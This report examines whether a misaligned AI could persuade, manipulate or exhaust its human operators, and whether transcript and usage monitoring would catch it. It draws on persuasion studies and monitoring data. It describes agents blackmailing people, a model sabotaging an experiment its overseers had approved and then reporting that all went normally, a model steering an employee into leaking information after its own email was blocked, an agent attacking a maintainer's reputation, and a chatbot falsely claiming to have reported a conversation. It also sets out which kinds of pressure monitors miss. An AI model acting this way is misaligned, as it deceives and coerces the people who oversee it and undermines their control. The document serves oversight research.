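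A score of zero can also mean that a model has learned the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas much like the blackmail scenario. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike those dilemmas it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. Training on examples in which Claude gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical problems worked as well with a small fraction of the data, and the improvement seemed to carry over better to other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

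Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's proposed change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A year earlier, Anthropic had known of no such behaviour outside tests. The attack may well have been stressful, but it put pressure on him through his reputation and did not depend on his being tired or unwell.

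In the new tests, models mostly achieved their goals without upsetting anyone. In one scenario, a research team at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. As the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, it could change the experiment's files, so it didn't need to persuade anyone. It swapped one file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally.

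In the test closest to an operator's situation, another AI plays Jenny, a fictional junior researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the team's assistant, discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading safety claim. Managers tell it to drop the matter, and the system blocks its attempt to email outside auditors. Claude then lists Jenny in its private reasoning as a possible ally who is "scared but possibly willing to act". It sends her the evidence, explains how a human could get the information out and helps her word a message to researchers at other companies, which she posts.

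The assistant had noticed Jenny's fear but didn't try to make it worse. It told her it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, promised she wouldn't be alone, thanked her for believing it, and was honest about the risk to her job. Lynch and colleagues saw signs of moral conflict in its reasoning rather than calculated manipulation, but they still object that it steered an employee into doing what it had no permission to do itself. The assistant was asking for something that took courage, and Jenny might have been too frightened to post anything if it had kept her awake and anxious for weeks.

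## How strong is persuasion by argument alone, and does a tired listener make it stronger?

Claude won over the simulated Jenny with evidence and practical help. In text conversations with real people, AI now changes minds more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do, apparently because it supplies more information faster. Tiredness would probably make this kind of persuasion weaker when the AI's arguments are good, because a tired person takes in less of them, and stronger mainly when the arguments are bad. That conclusion rests on older research into how people respond to messages they can't fully follow, since there are no experiments on AI persuasion of tired people to go by.

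### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a partner trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

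The AI's human rivals included 56 elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at a big international tournament and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further toward their position than the comparison chat did. The effect was 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 7.2 for the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

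AI moved people by 13 to 14 points. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual human who did better than the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AI wrote about five times as much per message as the debaters and replied almost instantly. To narrow the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a practice tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

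| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Shift beyond the comparison chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | 13 to 14 points |

Coaching barely helped the debaters, and the improvement could be due to chance. But the coached debaters tied with the AI when it was limited to human length and speed. So under those limits, AI is about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and its lead without them comes from how much more it can write in the same time.

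The number of fact-checkable claims seems to matter most. The unlimited AI made about 37 per conversation, and the limited one about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The limits also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies, so the experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasiveness. But human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

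An operator reading an agent's explanation of a proposed action sees the same sort of text, produced quickly and full of claims. She usually knows much more about her subject than these participants knew about theirs, which may protect her a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. She also knows she is dealing with an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

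### Persuasion and accuracy

A 2025 study in *Science*, covering nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations about politics, had already pointed to information as the main source of AI's persuasiveness. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, the density of checkable claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between models. Model size mattered only modestly. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the right instructions by up to 27%, so a small model that anyone can download could become very persuasive.

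The more persuasive a model was, the less accurate its information tended to be. This partly helps oversight, because an operator can catch false claims, but participants in the 2026 experiments mostly didn't. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

Those participants were judging unfamiliar policy claims in the middle of a conversation. An operator can often check an agent's claims against logs or code, if she has the time and energy. A tired operator is more likely to skip the check, so lost sleep could help a dishonest AI even if it didn't make the AI's arguments seem more convincing.

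### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion on a survey is easier than getting someone to do something, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They compared an AI with canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

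*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition and 6.1 points more likely to give money they had earned for charity to the organisation behind it.

In the false-confession experiment, a night without sleep raised the share of participants who signed a false statement at the first request by 32 percentage points. That is larger than the conversation's effect on petition signing, but the numbers are only roughly comparable because signing a petition and confirming a false statement are different acts. Persuasive conversation is much more practical for an AI, though, because it can talk with any operator who reads its messages but would struggle to keep her awake all night.

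The effects of these conversations mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on giving was detectable after about four and a half months.

If an AI wants a single approval, it matters little that persuasion fades, because the operator acts the same day. Fading would matter more if the AI wanted her lasting support, though it could talk to her again every morning. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The donations also cost people less than a pound, whereas an operator who approves something dangerous could lose her job.

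### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

The AI in these experiments was mostly told to persuade with information. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a model also manipulates people, and whether that works. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

In each experiment, about a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had the hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, while with the rest it had instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.

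The researchers looked for eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", or portraying other people as outsiders or as bad
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

Another AI model searched the public policy conversations for these cues. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. The second figure is more relevant to misalignment because the model had a goal the participants didn't know about and used manipulative tactics without being told to. But the experimenters gave it that goal, so the result doesn't show that it would develop one on its own.

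Using more cues rarely made the model more successful. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards at strengthening people's existing views, reversing them, and getting people to agree to sign a petition. The version told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other but did no better. On finance, where the model was most effective overall, the instructions to manipulate helped it strengthen existing preferences but gave it no clear advantage in reversing them or in getting people to invest their bonus.

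People were less likely to change their minds or act as the model wanted when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, and a model may, for example, turn to fear when someone is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Still, the results don't support the idea that frightening people is a good way to persuade them, which fits the mixed evidence on anxiety and stress.

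### Advice about sleep aids

The health experiments come closest to the physiological route, because the AI tried to influence what people put into their bodies. Participants chose sleep, digestion or inflammation as their topic and read about two supplements that the researchers had made up. For sleep, one supplement worked quickly but could leave people groggy the next morning, while the other worked more slowly and had a lower risk of side effects. Participants then received arguments for one of the two supplements from either the model or the cards.

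After stating their final preference, participants could give up part of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial of the supplement. They could also ask to consult a health adviser. No one took anything, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

The AI had weaker and less consistent effects here than on the other topics. Without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, but with those instructions it was better than the cards at reversing a preference. Neither version had a reliable effect on whether people gave up money for a trial or asked to see an adviser.

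Participants also found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it had been given. They also note that the health cards, which quoted supposed reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. The AI's poor result may therefore be partly due to the strength of the cards it was compared with.

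These experiments offer some reassurance that an AI can't easily talk people into taking a substance. But both supplements were supposed to help, so choosing either one was reasonable, and each participant had only one conversation with a system they didn't know. Someone who has asked the same assistant about her insomnia for six months might trust it more. A misaligned model might also lack the caution about health that seems to have held Gemini back.

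### How people handle arguments they can't follow

Psychologists' best-known theory of what happens when someone is too distracted, uninterested or tired to think about a message is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. As *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media* explains, the theory describes two routes to persuasion. People take the central route when they examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know, and the peripheral route when they go by simple signs, such as whether the speaker seems credible or attractive. Attitudes formed on the central route should last longer and predict behaviour better.

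How carefully someone weighs an argument depends on their motivation and ability to think about it. Sleep loss could plausibly reduce both. If so, a tired operator would pay less attention to whether the agent's reasons for requesting more servers make sense, and more to whether the request looks professional or whether the agent has been right before.

The theory predicts that making it harder to think should help a bad argument and hurt a good one. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had found this pattern in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. Distraction increased agreement when the arguments were weak, presumably because students were too busy to find the flaws, and reduced it when the arguments were strong.

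Experiments with caffeine test the opposite case, in which the listener is more alert. In *Caffeine cognition and persuasion* (2005), people drank orange juice with or without caffeine and then read a case against voluntary euthanasia that contradicted their own views. The dose was 3.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, or about 245 mg for a 70 kg person, roughly the amount in two or three cups of coffee. People who had caffeine agreed with the message more, and they seem to have considered the arguments more carefully rather than simply becoming more agreeable.

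In *Effects of caffeine on persuasion and attitude change*, Martin, Hamilton and colleagues (2007) then varied how distracted people were. Caffeine increased persuasion when there was little distraction. Under high distraction, the message didn't change people's attitudes, with or without caffeine. In one of the two experiments, attitudes formed after caffeine were also more resistant to opposing arguments.

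None of these people had to go without sleep, and caffeine may do more than help people think. Martin and Martin (2013) studied something closer to ordinary tiredness in *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change*, giving 220 people strong or weak arguments at nine in the morning or seven in the evening. At their best time of day, people were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones. At their worst time, argument quality made no difference, and people changed their minds less overall.

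Another experiment, mentioned earlier, found that people admitted to more wrongdoing at their worst time of day. Together, the two results suggest that a person can be more likely to admit wrongdoing but harder to convince at the same time of day. An operator's tiredness might therefore help an AI that needed her signature but could hinder one that needed her to believe something.

### When would tiredness help an AI?

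A small calculation shows what the theory implies. Suppose an operator thinks through some share *p* of an agent's requests and decides the others by surface signs. Let *a* be the chance that she approves a request after thinking it through, and *s* the chance that she approves one on surface signs alone. Then

chance of approval = p × a + (1 − p) × s

If tiredness lowers *p* by *d*, the chance of approval changes by d × (s − a). Approval therefore becomes more likely only when *s* is larger than *a*, meaning the request looks better than it is.

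Suppose, with invented numbers, that tiredness cuts the share of requests she thinks through from 80% to 60%, and that she approves 60% of the others on surface signs. If the agent has a strong case, which she would approve 90% of the time after thinking it through, tiredness lowers her chance of approving it from 84% to 78%. If the case is weak, and she would approve it only 20% of the time after thinking it through, tiredness raises that chance from 28% to 36%.

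A strong case, in this sense, is one that convinces people who think about it, whether or not it is true. An AI that can write a convincing false justification would therefore do better with an alert reader. Tiredness would help it when careful reading would expose the lie, for example if it says it needs the servers for a test that the logs show it finished last week. The AI would then benefit because the reader checks its work less well, and its skill at arguing would matter little.

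### The case that tired people defer more

The main objection to this reasoning is that tiredness may also make surface signs more persuasive. Häusser and colleagues found that students who had been awake all night gave advice more weight, even though it was just a number with no reasons. An AI's good record is one of the strongest surface signs. If tiredness raised the operator's chance of approving on surface signs from 60% to 80%, then in the same example her chance of approving the strong case would rise slightly, from 84% to 86%, instead of falling, and her chance of approving the weak case would rise from 28% to 44%.

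A long list of claims could also persuade as a surface sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds something, whether more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the reader, or whether people just take a large number of arguments to mean the case is strong. If people are mostly impressed by the number, a tired reader who skims 300 words of confident detail might be more persuaded than a rested one. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that fast, long messages give people less chance to think of objections. They point out that such shallow persuasion ought to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. But so little of either effect remained after several months that this is weak evidence against shallow persuasion.

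The elaboration likelihood model can't settle the question, because it allows the same feature to work as an argument or as a surface sign. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that critics think this flexibility makes the model hard to prove wrong, but also that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported its central prediction. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes a rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, in which people can think about arguments and rely on surface signs at the same time. On that view, a tired operator might follow half of an agent's reasoning and trust the rest because of the agent's reputation.

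The few studies that looked directly at sleep have mixed results. Popular Science's *Poor sleep can make you more susceptible to conspiracy theories* describes research on more than 1,000 people that linked poor sleep to conspiracy beliefs, particularly after people had seen conspiracy material. This fits the idea that tired people accept weak arguments more easily, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to sleep badly, so depression or other problems could explain part of the link.

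Tiredness can make listeners less impressed by superficial qualities such as charisma. In *Too tired to inspire or be inspired* (2016), students who had slept badly found speakers less charismatic, apparently because they were in a worse mood. According to HuffPost, 51 of the 109 students had to answer hourly surveys through the night, and they rated the speakers 14% lower than the others did. An AI that relied on charm would presumably also seem less charismatic to an exhausted operator.

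The most relevant study for an operator who has had several short nights is *Deliberation enhances the confirmation bias in politics* (Dickinson, 2020). Dickinson analysed 197 students randomly assigned to attempt either five to six or eight to nine hours of sleep a night. After at least five nights, the students rated the strength of arguments about gun control. More liberal students rated the arguments for gun rights as weaker, and this bias was about equally strong in both sleep groups. Several short nights don't seem to have made the students more open to arguments they disagreed with, though Dickinson didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

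A capable AI might notice that an operator was tired and write shorter, simpler messages that she could still follow. But it would then give up the volume of information that seems to make it more persuasive than human experts. If it matched the debaters' length and speed, it would still be about as persuasive as they are, but it could write just as briefly to an operator who had slept well.

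## What would reading the conversations catch?

Reading the conversations would probably catch an AI that encouraged an operator to drink or openly threatened her, but it would probably miss one that deprived her of sleep through individually harmless messages. AI companies already use people or software to monitor transcripts on a large scale, though mostly to find users who break the rules or are in distress. Looking for an AI that is wearing someone down is a different task, and published results provide little direct evidence about it.

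### How companies screen conversations

People send AI systems far too many messages for anyone to read them all, so companies combine several methods. The cheapest is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked the AI to translate it.

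An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that rates how well a conversation fits a written description of some kind of conduct. A company can adapt a judge to a new problem by writing a new description, but a large model costs more to run than a simple classifier.

Both methods usually look at one conversation or message at a time. Clio, the Anthropic tool that Tamkin and colleagues built, looks for patterns across many. A model summarises each conversation, and the tool groups similar summaries and titles each group. In a test on nearly 20,000 made-up chats, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

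Clio found a large group of accounts that were all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they revealed coordinated abuse. This is encouraging for detecting the physiological route, where each message may also be harmless. But Clio found that pattern because many accounts were doing the same thing. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case, and an AI wearing down two operators would be very rare.

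Human reviewers usually come last. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff could read flagged conversations, and the company did not automatically punish accounts based on Clio's groups. People can consider context, but they are slow and disagree with each other. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health conversations, the raters agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

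### What screening has found

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society points out that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represented 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

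To measure this, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and analysed real traffic. It calls the estimates initial and warns that they could change significantly, because small differences in method can greatly affect the results when something is this rare. It doesn't say how often its system was wrong.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates of how common these conversations are. Its more recent figures are about how its models respond. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

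The 2025 rates describe only the condition of users. People with mania typically feel less need for sleep, so many of the 560,000 were presumably sleeping very little, but the figure can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to that.

Anthropic's study of its own users came closer to measuring an assistant's influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation moves someone toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A small model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe".

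About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* gives the rate for distorted actions as one in 6,000. Both figures are ratings of what could happen. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, though misled users may never have come back to say so.

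About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The signs of vulnerability included disrupted sleep and substance dependence, so an AI judge can detect a bad physical state when a user mentions it. But the study treated these as conditions that may make people easier to influence, and didn't examine whether the assistant had helped cause them.

The definition of disempowerment also leaves out most of what matters here. Sharma and colleagues say it concerns outcomes, not capacities, so an assistant that left someone exhausted but accurately informed and still acting on their own values would not count as disempowering them. Dassanayake and colleagues' list of manipulation techniques has much the same gap.

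The screening step was designed to discard purely technical use, which made sense for a study of consumers. But most of what an operator and a coding agent write to each other is purely technical, so a company that reused the same system to protect its operators might discard the relevant conversations before the better model read them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers far fewer people in much more depth. It uses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. An AI judge checked the messages for 28 kinds of behavior, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts.

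More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered, affirmed or echoed the user. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The 19 users are not representative, so these percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general.

One result bears indirectly on sleep. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Longer conversations can keep people up late, but Moore and colleagues didn't measure sleep. People who were already absorbed may also have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking. None of the 28 descriptions concerns lost sleep, alcohol or drugs.

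Companies can also miss a problem that is already widespread. After a series of updates, ChatGPT began to act more like a friend and confidant. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see the scale of the disturbing conversations that followed.

### Encouragement to drink or take drugs

An AI that works through text has to put any encouragement to drink or take drugs into words. If a coding agent suggested that the researcher have a few glasses of wine to get through the evening, a reader could tell from that message alone that something was wrong. Remarks about alcohol would also stand out among messages about servers and software tests.

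Screening is harder when the user is already asking about a substance. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude what to take that morning. Whether an answer was dangerous would depend on the user's prescriptions and health, which someone reading the transcript may not know. A judge also has to distinguish real advice from fiction and from attempts to make drug use safer.

An AI's omissions are even harder to see. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned not to mention the risks of smoking, and a reader would notice that only if they knew what a good answer should have included. There seems to be no published test of how reliably a judge can detect such encouragement or omissions in real conversations.

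### Threats and alarm

Open threats are easy to see. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the models threatened Kyle in plain writing, and a reader could recognise the threats with almost no other context.

Alarming messages are much harder to judge because companies want their agents to warn them when something is wrong. Suppose an agent tells the researcher at 11 p.m. that someone may have broken into the servers. A real warning would be useful even though it disrupts her night, but an agent that invented the break-in could send the same message. A reader would have to check the servers' logs to tell the difference.

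The list of manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues used has the same difficulty. It includes appeals to fear and false urgency, though nothing about the body, and a judge can't tell that urgency is false without knowing the facts. A classifier that flagged messages just for being frightening would mostly flag honest warnings.

A longer record can reveal a pattern of false warnings. If 40 of an agent's 50 urgent warnings in a year turned out to be baseless, the company should investigate, regardless of whether the cause was misalignment or a badly set alarm threshold. But this check wouldn't catch an agent whose warnings were true, no matter how much sleep people lost because of them.

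### Lost sleep

Suppose that over two months the agent often finishes a piece of work late in the evening, reports good progress and asks the researcher what to do next. She usually stays up to answer. Each message is polite, accurate and relevant to her job, so a judge that reads them one at a time has no reason to flag any of them. The harm comes from the repeated late-evening requests, a pattern that a reader can see only in the whole history.

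OpenAI has recognised, in describing its work on preventing violence and other harm, that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within or across conversations is more concerning. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) announced updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time. These measures are for people who may hurt themselves or others, so they would detect little in a tired engineer's conversations.

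Even for those serious dangers, a system that relies on history may react too late. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that set up more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, and only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered them. OpenAI said the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work, because much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts long enough for the controls to be active.

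The largest log that Moore and colleagues received had 121,415 messages over 583 days. A person would need about 340 hours to read it all at ten seconds a message. Software is much faster, but it has to connect messages written months apart. Moore and colleagues gave their judge only three earlier messages along with each one it rated, and privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations.

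A full reading can turn up things that nobody had noticed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read all the chats of Brooks, a user who had become delusional. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A company therefore can't rely on an AI's statement that it has reported a problem.

But Brooks's delusions appeared in the text of the conversations, whereas the researcher may never mention her sleep to a coding agent. Even her full history might show only that she worked late, not whether she would have stayed up anyway or whether a baby woke her at four. The times of her messages could reveal more than their content, but checking those times falls under usage monitoring.

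### How this compares with a false argument

False arguments can be hard to catch even though they are visible in the conversation. Participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly couldn't tell how honest the AI was, and someone reading the transcript later would have the same difficulty unless they checked the claims. An argument can also mislead by leaving out everything on the other side, and then every claim may pass the check.

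Still, a reader who suspects a false argument knows what to check. If the agent says it needs the servers for a test, the claim stays in the record and the reader can check whether the test exists. An agent that made the researcher lose sleep may not have made any claim to check.

| Conduct | Visible in a single message? | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging drink or drugs | Usually | Context, such as a prescription or whether the chat is fiction |
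| Leaving out a health risk | No | Knowledge of the risk |
| Open threat | Yes | Very little |
| Alarm | Yes, but it resembles an honest warning | The facts about the supposed danger |
| Costing someone sleep | Rarely | The whole history, and probably information from outside it |
| False argument | Yes, but it may look true | The facts, for example from logs or code |
| One-sided argument | Yes, but every claim may be true | The facts that the argument leaves out |

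Transcript monitoring is therefore better at catching talk of drink, drugs and blackmail than at catching dishonest arguments, and worst at catching lost sleep.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Even conduct that is easy to recognise can be hard to find when it is rare. Suppose that 10 of one million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. It would catch 9 of the 10 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

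In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *w* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = (c × b) / (c × b + w × (1 − b))

When *b* is much smaller than *w*, as it is here, false alarms far outnumber the real cases. Catching all 10 harmful conversations instead of 9 would barely change the ratio. Reducing false alarms would help far more, which is why companies add further stages of review.

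Suppose an AI judge with the same error rates reads everything that the classifier flagged, and people with the same error rates then read what the judge flagged. If the stages make their mistakes independently, the results look like this:

| Stage | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
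| After the AI judge | About 8 | About 100 | 7.5% |
| After human review | About 7 | About 1 | 88% |

At 15 minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 2,500 hours to read everything the classifier flagged, which is more than a year's work for one person. If the AI judge screened the flagged conversations first, they would need 27 hours. But each stage misses some real cases, and later stages cannot recover them.

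In practice, the stages probably don't make independent mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a violent short story, the judge may wrongly flag it too. If the judge wrongly kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and people would need about 500 hours to read them.

The error rates in the example may also be too optimistic. Moore and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on a random sample of messages. The judge caught 76% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest, and only 39% of its flags were correct. With those rates, the first stage in the example would produce about 118,000 false alarms. Two of the researchers also read every message the judge had marked as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as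 a filter before human review.

In Anthropic's study, the first stage missed about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated as moderate or severe. That matters little for estimating a rate, but it would be serious if the missed conversations included one in which an operator gave away access to a model's weights.

The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI is cautious about its estimates. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, the classifier in the example would flag about 1.06% of all users, 15 times the true share. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

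All of these figures could also get worse as AI systems improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how well today's oversight would work on more capable systems and what could weaken it. Anthropic used Claude models to rate conversations with Claude, which is reasonable for studying consumers, but if the company suspected that Claude itself was misaligned, a judge from a different developer would be safer.

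The base-rate problem is much smaller for operators than for the public because there are so few of them. Suppose a company has 200 operators, an AI is wearing down one of them, and a judge reads each person's entire history with the error rates from the first example. The judge would have a 90% chance of catching the real case and would produce about two false alarms, and a manager could look into every flagged case in a day or two. Nobody has shown that a judge can detect lost sleep from a history with anything near that accuracy, and for the reasons above it may not be possible from the text alone. Those error rates seem much more achievable for detecting encouragement to drink, take drugs or give in to a threat.

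## Could usage records reveal a slow effect on people's sleep and health?

Usage records could easily show that an AI system was making millions of people go to bed slightly later, but probably not that it was doing the same to a few operators. Usage monitoring means studying when, how long and how often people use a system, without necessarily reading what they wrote. It could pick up a pattern that is hard to see in single messages, such as an agent's polite progress reports keeping a researcher up night after night. But bedtimes vary a lot, and people who can't sleep often reach for a phone, so a late message may be a result of sleeplessness rather than its cause.

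### What the records contain

A provider normally knows when each message arrived. From those times alone, a company can work out:

- when someone sent their first message of the day and their last one at night
- how long each session lasted
- what share of their use fell at night
- whether the person or the agent started each exchange.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025, each recorded with its date, time, country and application. Software labelled the topics, and no researcher read the conversations. On desktop computers, work and careers were the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while religion and philosophy rose in the ranking at night. The study sampled conversations instead of following individuals, so it can't show whether anyone was staying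 up later. It also left out business accounts, which operators would normally use at work.

Employers also have usage records. Microsoft (2025) announced daily figures that show organisations how intensively their staff use Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The figures are meant to track adoption, but the same kind of record could show who is working late at night.

*Intelligent Virtual Assistant knows Your Life* (2018) examined four months of logs from one participant's Amazon Alexa devices. The participant usually first spoke to Alexa between 8:00 and 10:10 a.m., and the logs contained a weekday alarm set for 7:50. The researchers concluded that someone with the logs could infer when the participant woke up and went to sleep.

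Typing speed and errors are harder to get. A search engine that suggests searches as people type receives every keystroke, but a chatbot usually receives a message only when the user sends it. A company that wanted to measure its operators' typing speed would have to record it on their computers.

### Typing after a short night

The largest study of typing and sleep, *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017), covered 31,793 people in the US who had agreed to link their Bing searches to sleep data from a Microsoft wristband. Over 18 months, the researchers collected data on 3.1 million nights of sleep and about 75 million keystrokes and clicks. They measured the time between keystrokes, which averaged 225 milliseconds, and how long people took to click on a search result.

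After two nights in a row with less than six hours in bed, people's keystrokes were 4.8% slower and their clicks 7.3% slower over the next day than after two longer nights. Typing speed took six days to return to normal. However, these people averaged another 2.5 short nights in the following week, compared with 0.4 for people who had slept longer, so the slow recovery may partly reflect continued lack of sleep.

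People also typed 7.3% more slowly the day after going to bed at least an hour later than usual, even when they still spent seven to eight hours in bed. A record of late nights could therefore be informative even if an operator sleeps in to make up the hours.

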